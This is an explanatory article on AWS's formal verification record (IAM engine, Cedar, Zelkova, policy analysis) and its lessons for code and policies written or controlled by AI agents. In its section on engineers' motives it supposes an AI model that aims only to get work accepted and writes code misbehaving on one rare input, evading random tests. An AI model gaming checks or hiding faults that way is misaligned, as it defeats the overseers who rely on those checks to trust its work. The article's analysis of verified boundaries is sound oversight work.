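# What Amazon's formal verification record implies for software that AI models write or control

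## What AWS has proved and what people infer from it for AI

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents storage, databases and computing power to other organisations. Since 2011 its engineers have used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what software must do and checking that it does so in more cases than ordinary tests could reach. They have applied these techniques to storage systems, databases, cryptography, network configurations and the code that decides who may read what. AI models now write and operate software, and some people treat the AWS record as evidence that AI systems could come with mathematical guarantees too. Others think AI systems are a different kind of thing from what AWS has checked.

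### One small program

For example, a simple program stores values under keys and keeps its current contents, s, as a list of key-value pairs. The operation put(s, k, v) stores the value v under the key k by adding a new pair to the front of the list. The operation get(s, k) looks up the value under k by searching from the front until it finds a pair with that key.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do. Two equations will serve here:

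- get(put(s, k, v), k) = v
- get(put(s, k, v), j) = get(s, j), whenever j is a different key from k

So a lookup returns the value most recently stored under a key, and storing something under one key doesn't change what is stored under the others. A tester would try a few keys and values, but a *formal proof* covers every case within the specification, which here means infinitely many keys, values and lists. The proof for this program is short. After a put, the pair (k, v) is at the front of the list, so a lookup of k finds it first and returns v. A lookup of any other key j skips that pair and searches s as it would have before the put. Once someone has written this argument in a formal language, a small program called a *proof checker* can accept or reject it, regardless of who wrote it. In Lean, a popular system for such proofs, the checker is called the kernel.

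The programmer might now add a delete operation that removes the first matching pair. If a program stores 1 under key 7, then stores 2 under key 7, then deletes key 7, a lookup returns 1, because the older pair is still in the list. The proof is still valid because neither equation mentions deletion, which is a gap in the specification. The extreme case is a *vacuous specification*, such as "a lookup returns a value or nothing", which nearly any program meets.

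An *SMT solver* could have caught the mistake if there had been a third equation, stating that a lookup after a delete finds nothing. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers, strings and similar data can be made true, and if so, gives an example. If it searched for a list of at most two entries that breaks the new equation, it would find one with two values under the same key.

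*Model checking* suits programs in which several things happen at once. If a put has to write the value to disk and then update an index, the machine may crash or another user's request may run between the two steps. A model checker searches the reachable states of a model of the system, exhaustively or within bounds, for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there.

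All these methods rest on *assumptions*, which a proof takes for granted. The argument about the list assumes that memory keeps what the program puts there, that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that no other program changes the list. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* defines verification as determining whether code can violate its specification on any input that meets the assumptions.

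### Models, tests and proofs

People often call everything AWS does in this field "verification", though the methods differ greatly. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 paper by the AWS engineers Brooker and Desai, surveys the company's methods under the subtitle "Leveraging Formal and Semi-formal Methods". Its broad definition of these methods includes theorem proving and model checking, but also fuzzing (feeding a program many generated inputs) and monitoring running systems. Brooker and Desai acknowledge that much of this is testing.

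The oldest work concerns designs. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014; later version in *Communications of the ACM*, April 2015) describes ten large systems that engineers had modelled in TLA+, a specification language built on set theory and logic. The listed models run from about 100 to 940 lines. One covered the replication system of DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. Tim Rath, the creator of its replication mechanisms, had already run fault-injection tests on the code and written informal proofs of the design. The model checker, running on a cluster of ten machines, then found a bug that could lose customer data. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. In another case, engineers already knew of a bug that had surfaced only after months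 of testing. The checker found it within seconds, then showed that the fix they had designed and reviewed still failed through a different sequence of events.

These are impressive results about models. Rath's checker covered an instance of the system that he judged large enough to give very high confidence, which is weaker than a proof for every size. It also checked only the properties someone had written down. Newcombe and colleagues record a liveness bug, in which something that should eventually happen might never happen. Their model of a lock manager failed to reveal it because they had not checked liveness.

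Many AWS engineers found TLA+ too close to pure mathematics, so since 2019 the company has developed P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send each other messages. Its best-known use is in S3, AWS's main storage service. S3 used to be eventually consistent, so a read shortly after a write could return old data. To guarantee that a read always reflects the latest write, the team had to change the protocols of the index that S3 uses to find objects. According to Brooker and Desai, modelling the new protocols in P let the team remove several design bugs early and try optimisations it would otherwise have thought risky.

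ShardStore, the software that keeps S3's data on individual disks, has a specification much closer to its running code. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) say they do not aim for full formal verification, which they call "currently impractical for storage systems at this scale and level of complexity". ShardStore is a much larger version of the small program above, with some 44,000 lines of code, crash recovery, garbage collection and many operations running at once. Its specification is 450 lines of reference models, which are ordinary code with the same interface as the real components but a simpler implementation. For the index, the reference model is a simple hash table. A test harness generates random sequences of operations, applies each one to both the model and the real component, and reports any disagreement.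 The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before each deployment.

The test harness found a bug in ShardStore that a person would be unlikely to think of testing for, and automatically reduced it to a short example. ShardStore marks each piece of data on disk with a two-byte header and puts a random identifier at both ends. The bug could occur when the closing identifier spilled onto a second page of the disk, a crash destroyed that page, and the store then wrote a new piece of data starting there. If the lost bytes happened to match the header, the clean-up routine would mistake the damaged piece for an intact one, skip the new piece behind it and lose the new data.

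Bornholt and colleagues count 16 issues that the checks kept out of production. By their descriptions, two of these were faults in a reference model, so the specification needed debugging as well as the program. They had no effective way to check crashes and concurrent operations together. The random tests also missed one bug, which a human reviewer caught, because every test used a cache so large that the faulty path hardly ever ran. They write that a clean result means only that the checks could not find a bug. Even so, Brooker and Desai say that supplying the right answers for tests, as an oracle, is perhaps the most important use of formal specifications at AWS.

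AWS rarely uses proof in the sense of the two equations. Brooker and Desai reserve it for cases where other methods do not suffice, especially critical security boundaries such as Cedar, an authorization language, and Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. AWS also uses proof in cryptography. Its engineers sped up a common encryption routine by up to 94 percent on one of Amazon's own processors and used the theorem prover HOL Light to prove that the faster code was still correct. An earlier code-level project covered 171 entry points in a library of basic C functions, "with some assumptions", and took one full-time verification engineer and two interns working with the developers.

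The work that full verification takes explains much of this selectiveness. ShardStore's models and test harnesses make up 13 percent of its code base. Bornholt and colleagues cite overheads of three to ten times the size of the code for fully verified storage systems. Kathleen Fisher, who led a military research programme on software that resists attack, gave a similar ratio in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. She said that seL4, a small operating-system core, has about 100,000 lines of proof for its 10,000 lines of code.

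Nearly all the figures for what AWS gained from formal verification come from AWS employees and their co-authors. When engineers say that no other technique would have found a bug, that is an informed opinion that nobody tested with a comparison group. Outsiders can check some of the work more easily because AWS has published the Cedar code with its proofs and test procedures.

### The difficulties AWS engineers list themselves

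When engineers hear about TLA+, they usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues wrote, "The answer is that we don't." Five years later, CPS-VO's *Formal Methods at Scale* listed this problem first among nine open difficulties. It consists of notes on a 2019 talk by Byron Cook, the scientist who founded AWS's Automated Reasoning Group and who defines automated reasoning as the algorithmic search for proofs. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks a running system's logs afterwards to see whether the P specification allows what happened. This narrows the gap between design and code considerably, but it only covers executions that have already happened.

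Cook's 2019 list also includes tracking assumptions about the environment. He told Software Engineering Daily (2026), another podcast, that a team has to be "tasteful" about what it leaves unproved, and gave the compiler, the language runtime and the microprocessor as examples. On The Cognitive Revolution he said there are "always assumptions all the way down", so proof raises assurance but never to 100 percent. The assumptions can be false. Fisher recalled that CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output means the same as its input, at first relied on a wrong assumption about its parser. Its developers fixed the problem in a later version.

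Some failures happen even though every component meets its specification. For example, a server slows down for a moment, its clients time out and retry, the retries add load, and the server slows further. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict such behaviour from a model. Eleven years later, Brooker and Desai count these metastable failures, in which a system does not recover without intervention, among the most important causes of cloud outages. They now simulate them, but describe the tools as still at an early stage.

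Cook considers computing power a smaller problem than writing down the property to be proved, because very few people can get the details right in a rigid formal language. AWS made much the same point about S3 on its storage blog in 2021, describing specifications as often large, complex and in need of expert authors. Language models may ease that shortage, since they can translate plain English into logic, but they do not help much when people disagree about the rule. Cook told Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* that complex rules often contain contradictions nobody notices until a group tries to agree on what they mean. He said this had happened inside Amazon over the details of its own access policies.

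### Two readings

The argument has become pressing because AI agents now produce so much code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act by calling software tools. At AWS's conference in December 2026, one of its developer advocates said that teams which reorganised their work around agents had slowed down at first and later reached a median fourfold improvement, and that dozens of teams were releasing code at least ten times faster than in 2025. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026), an automatically generated news alert, reports these figures and adds that he gave no further details of the study. The figures are AWS's own and probably flattering. But even if the true figures are much lower, Cook is right to worry that a person who has to read the output of a thousand agents will miss things.

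Optimists argue that AWS has shown that guarantees scale to some of the largest computer systems in the world, and that the same methods can now be applied to AI. Cook, who has made this case most fully, told Vogels that a decade of proofs about critical components lets AWS rerun its existing tools on changes that AI agents make to those components. He compares a rulebook on medical leave to an access policy, and a group of cooperating agents to a group of cooperating cloud services, which AWS already knows how to analyse. He described to Software Engineering Daily an environment that would check an agent's commands and programs against written rules on confidentiality, integrity or availability before letting them run. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, went further when he launched Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against rules. He pointed out that an agent that errs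 in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a one-in-three chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37). ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes him as saying that with Greenlight "there is no chance of misinterpretation". That overstates what logic can do. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that Greenlight uses a language model to draft its rules from a company's documents. People approve the rules, but a misreading can still enter during drafting. Cook himself calls translating ordinary language into formal rules one of the biggest challenges in the field.

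Sceptics accept AWS's proofs but dispute what people infer from them about AI. AWS checked storage engines, protocols, cryptographic routines and access rules, which are conventional programs whose behaviour follows from code that people can read. People also had to specify what counted as correct, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, even if the specification is wrong. A key-value store needs just two or three equations, yet AWS engineers still made mistakes in specifications of that kind. No one has comparable equations for "this agent acts in its owner's interest" or "this model does no harm". Sceptics conclude that we can learn little about an AI model itself from AWS's record. They also think the record lends undeserved credibility to the more ambitious proposals for provably safe AI, which would need a mathematical description of the outside world, something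 AWS never attempted.

Both readings can be right because they may concern guarantees about different things. A *verified boundary* is a component with proved or formally analysed properties that stands between a language model and whatever the model can affect. Proving something about the boundary doesn't require understanding the model. The Firecracker proofs already have this form. According to Brooker and Desai, the boundary's critical properties hold whatever the program inside the virtual machine attempts. It should make no difference whether a person or an AI wrote that program. But the boundary can prevent only what someone has managed to express in its rules. Cook accepts a version of this limit. He thinks that whether a tax strategy permits a payment has a right answer that logic can check. He places the question of whether something is a bad thing to say nearer the statistical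 end, where he is less sure that his methods apply.

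## Two authorization engines that people specified and proved

AWS's strongest proofs concern software that decides whether to allow a request. When a program asks to read a file or start a server, an authorization engine checks the request against the customer's *policies*, written rules about which requests are allowed. A mistake in the engine could expose private data or lock customers out of their own systems. AWS has rebuilt its main engine in a language designed for proof and has developed another authorization system, Cedar, alongside a mathematical model.

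### Rebuilding the IAM engine

Every request to AWS, more than a billion per second, passes through the Identity and Access Management (IAM) engine. By 2019 Amazon wanted more assurance before changing this engine, so it spent four years building a replacement that would behave identically. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

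The engine takes a list of policies and a request. Each policy contains statements that allow or deny certain users certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under a condition. One statement might let a user called Eve read and write JPG files in her own folder if their names begin with "photo-". At the top level, the specification has three rules:

- If any matching statement denies the request, the answer is "explicit deny".
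- Otherwise, if any matching statement allows the request, the answer is "allow".
- Otherwise, the answer is "implicit deny".

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what matches, because conditions can involve wildcards, dates, internet addresses and Unicode text. The public documentation described this only semiformally. The team therefore read the old engine's Java code and documentation, and used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that relies on an SMT solver, to write down what they found.

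The team then had to check that its specification was right. The specification was executable, so they could compare its answers with the old engine's, at first using a temporary version of about 1,100 lines in another language. The ShardStore team also used this method, called *differential testing*, to compare its code with reference models. Random policies hardly ever match random requests, so nearly every answer would have been an uninteresting denial. The authorization team therefore wrote generators that produced matches much more often. In about three person-months, they found and corrected 13 differences between the specification and the old engine.

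They also proved 52 lemmas, which are smaller theorems they expected to be true of the specification. One is that a matching deny overrides any allow. Another is that two consecutive stars in a wildcard pattern mean the same as one. A failed proof would have meant that either the specification was wrong or the old engine did something nobody expected.

The team began proving properties of production code only after this. In the specification for wildcard matching, for example, a pattern that starts with a star matches a text if either the rest of the pattern matches the text or the whole pattern matches the text without its first character. This definition is easy to read, but trying both cases at every step can take exponential time. The production version uses a loop whose running time grows only with the square of the input length. It takes 220 lines of Dafny, including 111 that only guide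 the verifier and are removed when the code is compiled. The verifier checked that the loop returns the same answer as the specification for every pattern and every text. The team did this for essentially every function in the specification, one at a time, and wrote a total of 11,570 lines of specification and proof for 2,751 lines of implementation.

Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver handled fewer definitions at once. In the text-processing module, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of proof steps the team classed as brittle fell from 41 to 4.

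### From Dafny to live traffic

The old engine ran inside a large Java system, so the new one had to be in Java as well. Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, so the team wrote its own compiler for a subset of Dafny. This compiler produces Java that looks like a person wrote it, which let engineers who knew the old engine review it without learning Dafny.

The proof does not cover this step. The team assumed that their compiler translates correctly. To support this assumption, they compared the compiler with the standard one on random programs, which exposed several bugs. They also assumed that Java's standard library behaves as they had described it in a further 1,557 lines of Dafny.

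Throughout 2023 the new engine ran as a "shadow" of the old one. Both engines evaluated the same live requests, but only the old engine's decisions took effect. The team started with 0.1 percent of requests, gradually raised the share to 100 percent, and investigated every disagreement. This exposed seven more mismatches. One arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine kept the milliseconds, so in rare cases the two engines reached different decisions.

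Chakarov and colleagues traced all seven mismatches to the specification and none to the proofs or tools. The new code had therefore been proved to meet its specification and still gave answers that AWS did not want. The proof covered all inputs but could not show that the specification described the old engine. Live traffic tested that, but only for the requests that customers sent. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) requests, or about twelve days of traffic at a billion per second. AWS launched it in early 2024, ran the old engine as the shadow for another month, found no differences and switched it off.

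The new engine also cut average response time across AWS's services by 65 percent, which is roughly the threefold speed-up that the team reports. Cook's post on the AWS security blog, *An unexpected discovery*, gives a lower figure, 50 percent faster, without saying how AWS measured it. After shadow testing began, the team optimised the code several times and proved it again after each change, and no optimisation caused a wrong decision. I expect proofs to encourage bolder optimisation, but these figures do not isolate that effect, because the team was also rewriting code that was about ten years old.

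### Cedar's model and its production code

AWS introduced Cedar in 2023 for use inside other applications. In a to-do application, one Cedar policy might permit users to do anything with lists they own, while another forbids interns from creating lists. A validator checks policies in advance against a description of the application's data.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the Cedar team proved theorems about an executable model of the engine and validator, not about the code that runs in production. They wrote the production code separately in Rust and used differential testing to check that it agrees with the model. The model was originally in Dafny and is now in Lean. When Brooker and Desai write that the team proved Cedar's implementation secure, they mean the Dafny program.

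The team considered two ways to get a proof about the running code. They could have written everything in Lean and compiled it to C, but few programmers know Lean, it has few libraries, and debugging a failure might require working through generated C. They could also have verified the Rust code directly, but the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

They proved seven properties of the model:

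- A satisfied forbid policy always leads to denial.
- If no permit policy is satisfied, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit policy was satisfied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- The engine can skip policies that its selection algorithm marks as irrelevant without changing the decision.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.
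- Every function finishes.

The theorem about forbid policies has a very short proof. The model collects the satisfied forbid policies and the satisfied permit policies, and allows the request only if there are no forbids and at least one permit. But the theorem covers only satisfied policies, and Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. A forbid policy that misspells an attribute name may therefore forbid nothing, and the theorem remains true. The validator exists to catch such mistakes before evaluation, and proving that it does was the hardest part. That proof took 4,686 lines for a 532-line model, compared with 347 lines for the 897-line model of the rest of the engine.

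### What proof found and what testing found

Disselkoen and colleagues report that work on the model and its proofs uncovered four bugs, all in the validator. One could make the validator run forever. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it finishes, and the team noticed the bug while writing that proof. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered the bug.

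Testing found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the model, and eleven from testing properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024), a poster on the move from Dafny, reports 25 bugs from differential testing and also four from proof, so the testing figure depends on when and how the bugs were counted.

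These totals do not show that testing is the better method, because testing covered parts of Cedar that had no model, such as the parser, and was often done before the proofs. Three of the 21 bugs broke the validator's guarantee against type errors, and tests caught them before the team had finished the proof that would have exposed them.

Some of the disagreements came from faults in the model, such as rejecting a valid internet address. In another case, the two versions counted the length of a text in different units. The team decided that the length feature would confuse users and removed it. SoS-VO's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* reports that during the Dafny stage, the team sometimes treated the Rust code as the specification and tested the model against it before attempting any proofs.

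Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Most were in places the tests did not reach, such as the handling of malformed policies. But one was in the Rust code for the "in" operator, which decides whether a user or resource belongs to a group. Many access rules depend on this operator, but the test generator never produced an input that triggered the fault. A proof about the Rust code would have covered that input. The lack of such a proof is the main weakness of Cedar's approach compared with IAM's.

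Differential testing depends heavily on its generator. One of Cedar's early generators reached every line of the code, yet 35.5 percent of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false". A new generator cut this to 9.7 percent. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, says that Cedar now goes through about 100 million differential tests every night, and that AWS doesn't release a version until the Rust code and the model agree.

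Neither the proofs nor these tests protect the software around the engine, where a flaw can lead to a wrong access decision even if the engine is perfect. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) reported a flaw in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar. The flaw could cause data to be mistaken for another type as it passed between Java and Rust. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) reported that CedarJava handled input improperly, which could let someone inject a policy. Two months later, OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) described an authorization flaw in a component that connects Cedar to web servers. That flaw affected applications with different permissions for overlapping web addresses.

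### The conditions that made this possible

Both projects had advantages that most software projects lack. Some came from the task, so an AI model writing a similar program would have them too. Others came from the people and what they already had.

| Condition | IAM engine | Cedar | If an AI model writes the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, pure function | The answer depends only on the policies and the request | The same, plus data about users and resources | Keeps this if the task is equally self-contained |
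| A language designed for analysis | Dafny for the code | Lean for the model, and a policy language designed for automated analysis | Keeps this only if people require such a language |
| An old engine as reference | Yes, with live traffic | No, but the model and the Rust code served as checks on each other | Keeps this when it replaces existing software, loses it for new software |
| Authors who wanted a meaningful proof | 52 lemmas and a year of shadow tests | Seven theorems and daily tests | Loses this as a safe assumption |
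| Years of maintenance | Four years before launch | Continuous work on model, proofs and tests | Makes the labour cheaper, but people still have to decide what is correct |

A pure function always gives the same answer for the same inputs and changes nothing else, so a proof about it doesn't have to cover crashes or simultaneous operations, which made ShardStore so hard to verify. An AI-written authorization engine would be just as easy to specify as a human-written one. But much of the software people ask AI models to write includes databases, networks and user interfaces, and the IAM result is a poor guide to software of that kind.

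The old engine was probably the most valuable advantage in the IAM project. Comparison with it exposed 20 errors in the specification, 13 in early testing and 7 in live traffic. A proof could have exposed them only if someone had thought of the right lemma. A company that uses an AI model to translate an old program into a new language can run the same comparison. For a new program, it could follow Cedar and have a formal model and an implementation written separately. This works less well if one AI model writes both, since it may make the same mistake about the requirement in each.

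AI models have already helped with maintenance. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Cedar team took about six months to produce a working draft of its hand-written test generator of about 5,400 lines. The team then changed it in 39 of the following 41 months. Ng and colleagues wanted to derive a generator automatically, so they needed the validator's rules in a different logical form. They had Claude Opus 5.0, a language model made by Anthropic, translate the rules into 159 logical relations. They tested the translation against the original, then used the model to prove that each relation corresponds to the function it came from. Lean could check these proofs, so no one had to trust the language model. But the translation was still checked against a validator that people had written, tested and proved sound over several years.

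New features also require new proofs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports how long it took to add dates and durations to Cedar. Developers spent 26 working days on the formal model and its existing proofs, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous and they had to settle what it meant. A developer new to Lean spent another 8 days extending the proofs for the tools that analyse policies. An AI model might do much of the proof work faster, but it should ask someone before settling an ambiguity about access rights.

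Pant proposes that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". The IAM project suggests how much work this would leave for people. A third of its effort went into specification, proof and implementation, a third into the compiler, and a third into testing and validation. Even if machines did all the coding and proving, people would still have to check whether the specification was the one they wanted.

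The engineers' motives also matter. Dafny's verifier would have accepted a proof of a vacuous specification, but that proof would have been useless to engineers who had to replace a live engine without disturbing customers. They proved the extra lemmas and ran the shadow tests to find their own mistakes. An AI model trained to get its work accepted may not have that aim. If people fix a good specification in advance, a proof about the code itself limits the damage, because it covers every input no matter who wrote the code. Cedar's random tests, which compare its code with its formal model, offer less protection against such an AI. They are good at catching accidental errors, but a program that misbehaves only on one very rare input could pass 100 million of them every night.

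## Solver checks on access policies and cloud configurations written by AI

A correct authorization engine enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If a company's policy lets anyone on the internet read its payroll files, the proofs about the IAM engine guarantee that anyone can. AWS therefore also offers tools that check the policies themselves. It built them to find mistakes in its customers' policies. Because the tools don't depend on the author being careful, they work the same way on a policy written by a language model.

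### How a policy becomes a formula

AWS analyses IAM policies with a tool called Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described it in 2018. Zelkova translates a policy into a formula about a single request, with variables for who is asking, what they want to do and which resource they want to use. Conditions on dates or network addresses add further variables. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows:

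(at least one allow statement matches) AND NOT (at least one deny statement matches)

Backes and colleagues use a university course folder as an example. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, Zelkova uses an SMT solver to search for a request that makes "X AND NOT Y" true. No such request exists, so X is no more permissive than Y.

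The reverse question, "Y AND NOT X", has many solutions. One is a student who reads the class roster. Another is someone with no connection to the university who reads the answers, which Y allows because its only deny statement names students. Someone who wrote Y to keep the answers from students could easily overlook the second case.

Some customers used to look for such mistakes by searching their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a user's name. This can fail because small differences in wording change what a policy means. Backes and colleagues give two message queue policies that both appear to accept messages only from one named source. The second has the prefix "ForAllValues" on its condition, which makes the condition also hold when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to that queue. Zelkova correctly marks the first policy as closed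 and the second as open to the world.

These questions can be extremely hard in theory because policies can contain wildcards, but Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs three solvers at once and takes the first answer. By 2018, AWS services were calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't translate. A company that approves policies automatically should treat "unknown" as a failure, because otherwise it could approve a policy just because the policy was too complicated to check.

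Customers mostly use this technology through IAM Access Analyzer, which runs on Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), a conference abstract. Its original purpose was to condense a policy into a short list of statements about who has access, using a method described in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. In November 2023, AWS added checks that compare a policy with a customer's own standards before the policy takes effect. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams approve conforming changes automatically and spend their time on the others. The following June, AWS (2024) extended the checks to policies that grant public access or access to critical resources.

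These checks also apply to infrastructure code, the text files that describe the servers, databases and permissions a company wants, which a tool then builds. AWS's format for these files is CloudFormation. A workflow described on AWS's security blog runs two checks on every proposed change to a CloudFormation template. One tests whether the new policy is more permissive than a reference policy. The other looks for specific dangerous permissions, and in AWS's example it rejects a policy that would let its holder switch off or delete an audit log. The workflow would be the same if a coding agent had proposed the change. But it covers only the access policies in a template, so it would not catch a missing backup or a database that is too small.

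### Comparing a new policy with an old one

Suppose a language model edits an existing policy and someone wants to be sure that the new version allows nothing the old one did not. This is a claim about every possible request r: if new(r) is true, then old(r) is true. It fails only if there is some request for which

new(r) AND NOT old(r)

is true. The solver searches for such a request. If none exists, the claim holds for all requests, including those nobody thought of testing. If one exists, the solver can produce it as a counterexample.

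AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* applies this to an online shop. The shop gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units unless they include limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. If q stands for the number of units and L for "the order includes a limited-edition product", the two rules are:

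- old: q ≥ 50 AND NOT L
- new: q ≥ 50 AND NOT (L AND q > 200)

The edit loosens the rule, although the added condition makes it look tighter. The condition narrows the exception, and a narrower exception blocks fewer orders. Any newly allowed order must satisfy the new rule, which requires at least 50 units, so it can break the old rule only by including a limited-edition product. The new rule allows such orders only up to 200 units. The newly allowed orders are therefore exactly the limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units, and AWS's example is an order of 73 units.

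The reverse formula, old(r) AND NOT new(r), has no solution, because an order without limited editions never triggers the exception. The new rule is therefore strictly more permissive. Cedar Analysis, the tool AWS used here, reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, whose rule hadn't changed.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the shop may have wanted small orders of limited editions to get the discount. The solver can only show that the edit has this effect, so someone at the shop has to decide whether they want it.

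Cedar Analysis, which AWS released as open-source software in June 2025, can compare two versions of an access policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example in which a rewrite removes access by mistake. A photo-sharing application has one long policy that lets users see their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three shorter policies, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the forbid rule also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. The developer turns the forbid rule into an exception on the rule for public images, and the tool then reports that the new policies are equivalent to the original.

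A solver's result is reliable only if the policy was translated correctly into a formula. For Cedar, AWS wrote the translator in Lean and proved it correct, so if the analysis finds that a property holds, it holds for every request, and if the analysis reports a violation, a real violation exists. The proof covers Cedar's Lean model, so AWS still relies on the nightly differential tests to check that the production engine matches the model.

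### Letting a language model draft the policy

AWS now applies the same analysis to policies that a language model drafts in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. These policies determine which tools an agent may call. An administrator describes the rules in plain English, and the model translates them into Cedar. Another program generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, listing each tool and the type of each of its arguments. Cedar's validator then rejects any draft that refers to a nonexistent tool or compares a number with text.

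Drafts that pass go to Cedar Analysis, which looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The service sends any errors back to the model so it can correct them. When the administrator attaches the finished policies, Cedar Analysis checks them again as a set, and the operation fails with an explanation if they conflict.

AWS's post gives examples of the faults that this process can find:

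- A refund policy requires that the customer's tier be "Gold" and also "Platinum". The author meant "or". No customer can satisfy both conditions, so the policy can never allow anything.
- A discount policy applies to orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100 units, which means every order.
- One policy permits gold customers' refunds under $100, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid wins, so the permit has no effect.

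The solver can settle each case by checking whether a formula can be true. It searches for any request that satisfies the refund policy's conditions, any order that the discount policy would not allow, and any request that the conflicting pair's permit covers and its forbid does not. Each search finds nothing, which proves the fault. The conflicting pair also shows why AWS checks the whole set, since each policy looks sensible by itself.

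AWS says that this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since models make these mistakes and a precise error message helps fix them. How much accuracy improves depends on how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

### Coherent policies with the wrong meaning

The solver can't detect many errors because it finds only faults that are visible in the formula. It receives the draft policy and the schema, but not the administrator's English description, which it couldn't interpret anyway.

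Another discount policy in AWS's post covers platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except for limited-edition and seasonal products. Suppose the model omits the exception for seasonal products. The draft would still pass every check, because it refers only to real tools and fields, allows some orders, refuses others and conflicts with nothing. A draft that set the minimum at 5 items instead of 50 would also pass.

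*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) argues that when a language model is paired with a solver, the solver's verdict doesn't show whether the model translated its input into a formula faithfully. The paper cites AWS's checks among the deployed examples of such systems. If a translation reverses a "greater than" sign, some values may still satisfy the resulting formula. The solver then correctly returns "satisfiable" for both the faithful translation and the reversed one.

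Retrying doesn't fix errors that the checks can't detect, because the model stops revising once its draft passes. Any errors left in an accepted draft are therefore of this kind. An administrator who sees that a policy has passed mathematical analysis may read it less carefully, even though it still needs a careful reading.

Upper bounds offer a partial remedy. Backes and colleagues describe an administrator who wants the university's files to be readable only from its own network. She writes this as a policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether any request satisfies "draft AND NOT bound". If none does, the draft respects the limit, though it may have other errors. She can reuse the bound to check every later draft, whether a colleague or a language model wrote it. The bound is itself an IAM policy, so she needs no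 new language to write it.

### What the "up to 99%" figure measures

AWS has published figures on the translation step for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock Guardrails, which checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written rules. Cook said in an interview on Vogels's blog, All Things Distributed, that the product can verify accuracy "by up to 99%". The evidence is in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by An, Bayless and colleagues from AWS and academia. An earlier version by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) made the same claim.

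The system uses a language model to turn the company's document into variables and logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver compares the translations, and by default the system continues only if all three mean the same thing. The solver then checks whether, given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be true ("valid"), must be false ("invalid"), or could be either ("satisfiable").

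In one of the paper's examples, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly replies that this is not enough. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but the park also sells credits below face value. Using them reduces the discount, yet a visitor who buys 15 credits pays $35.34 in total. Given a correct translation of the rules into logic, the solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had accepted the answer.

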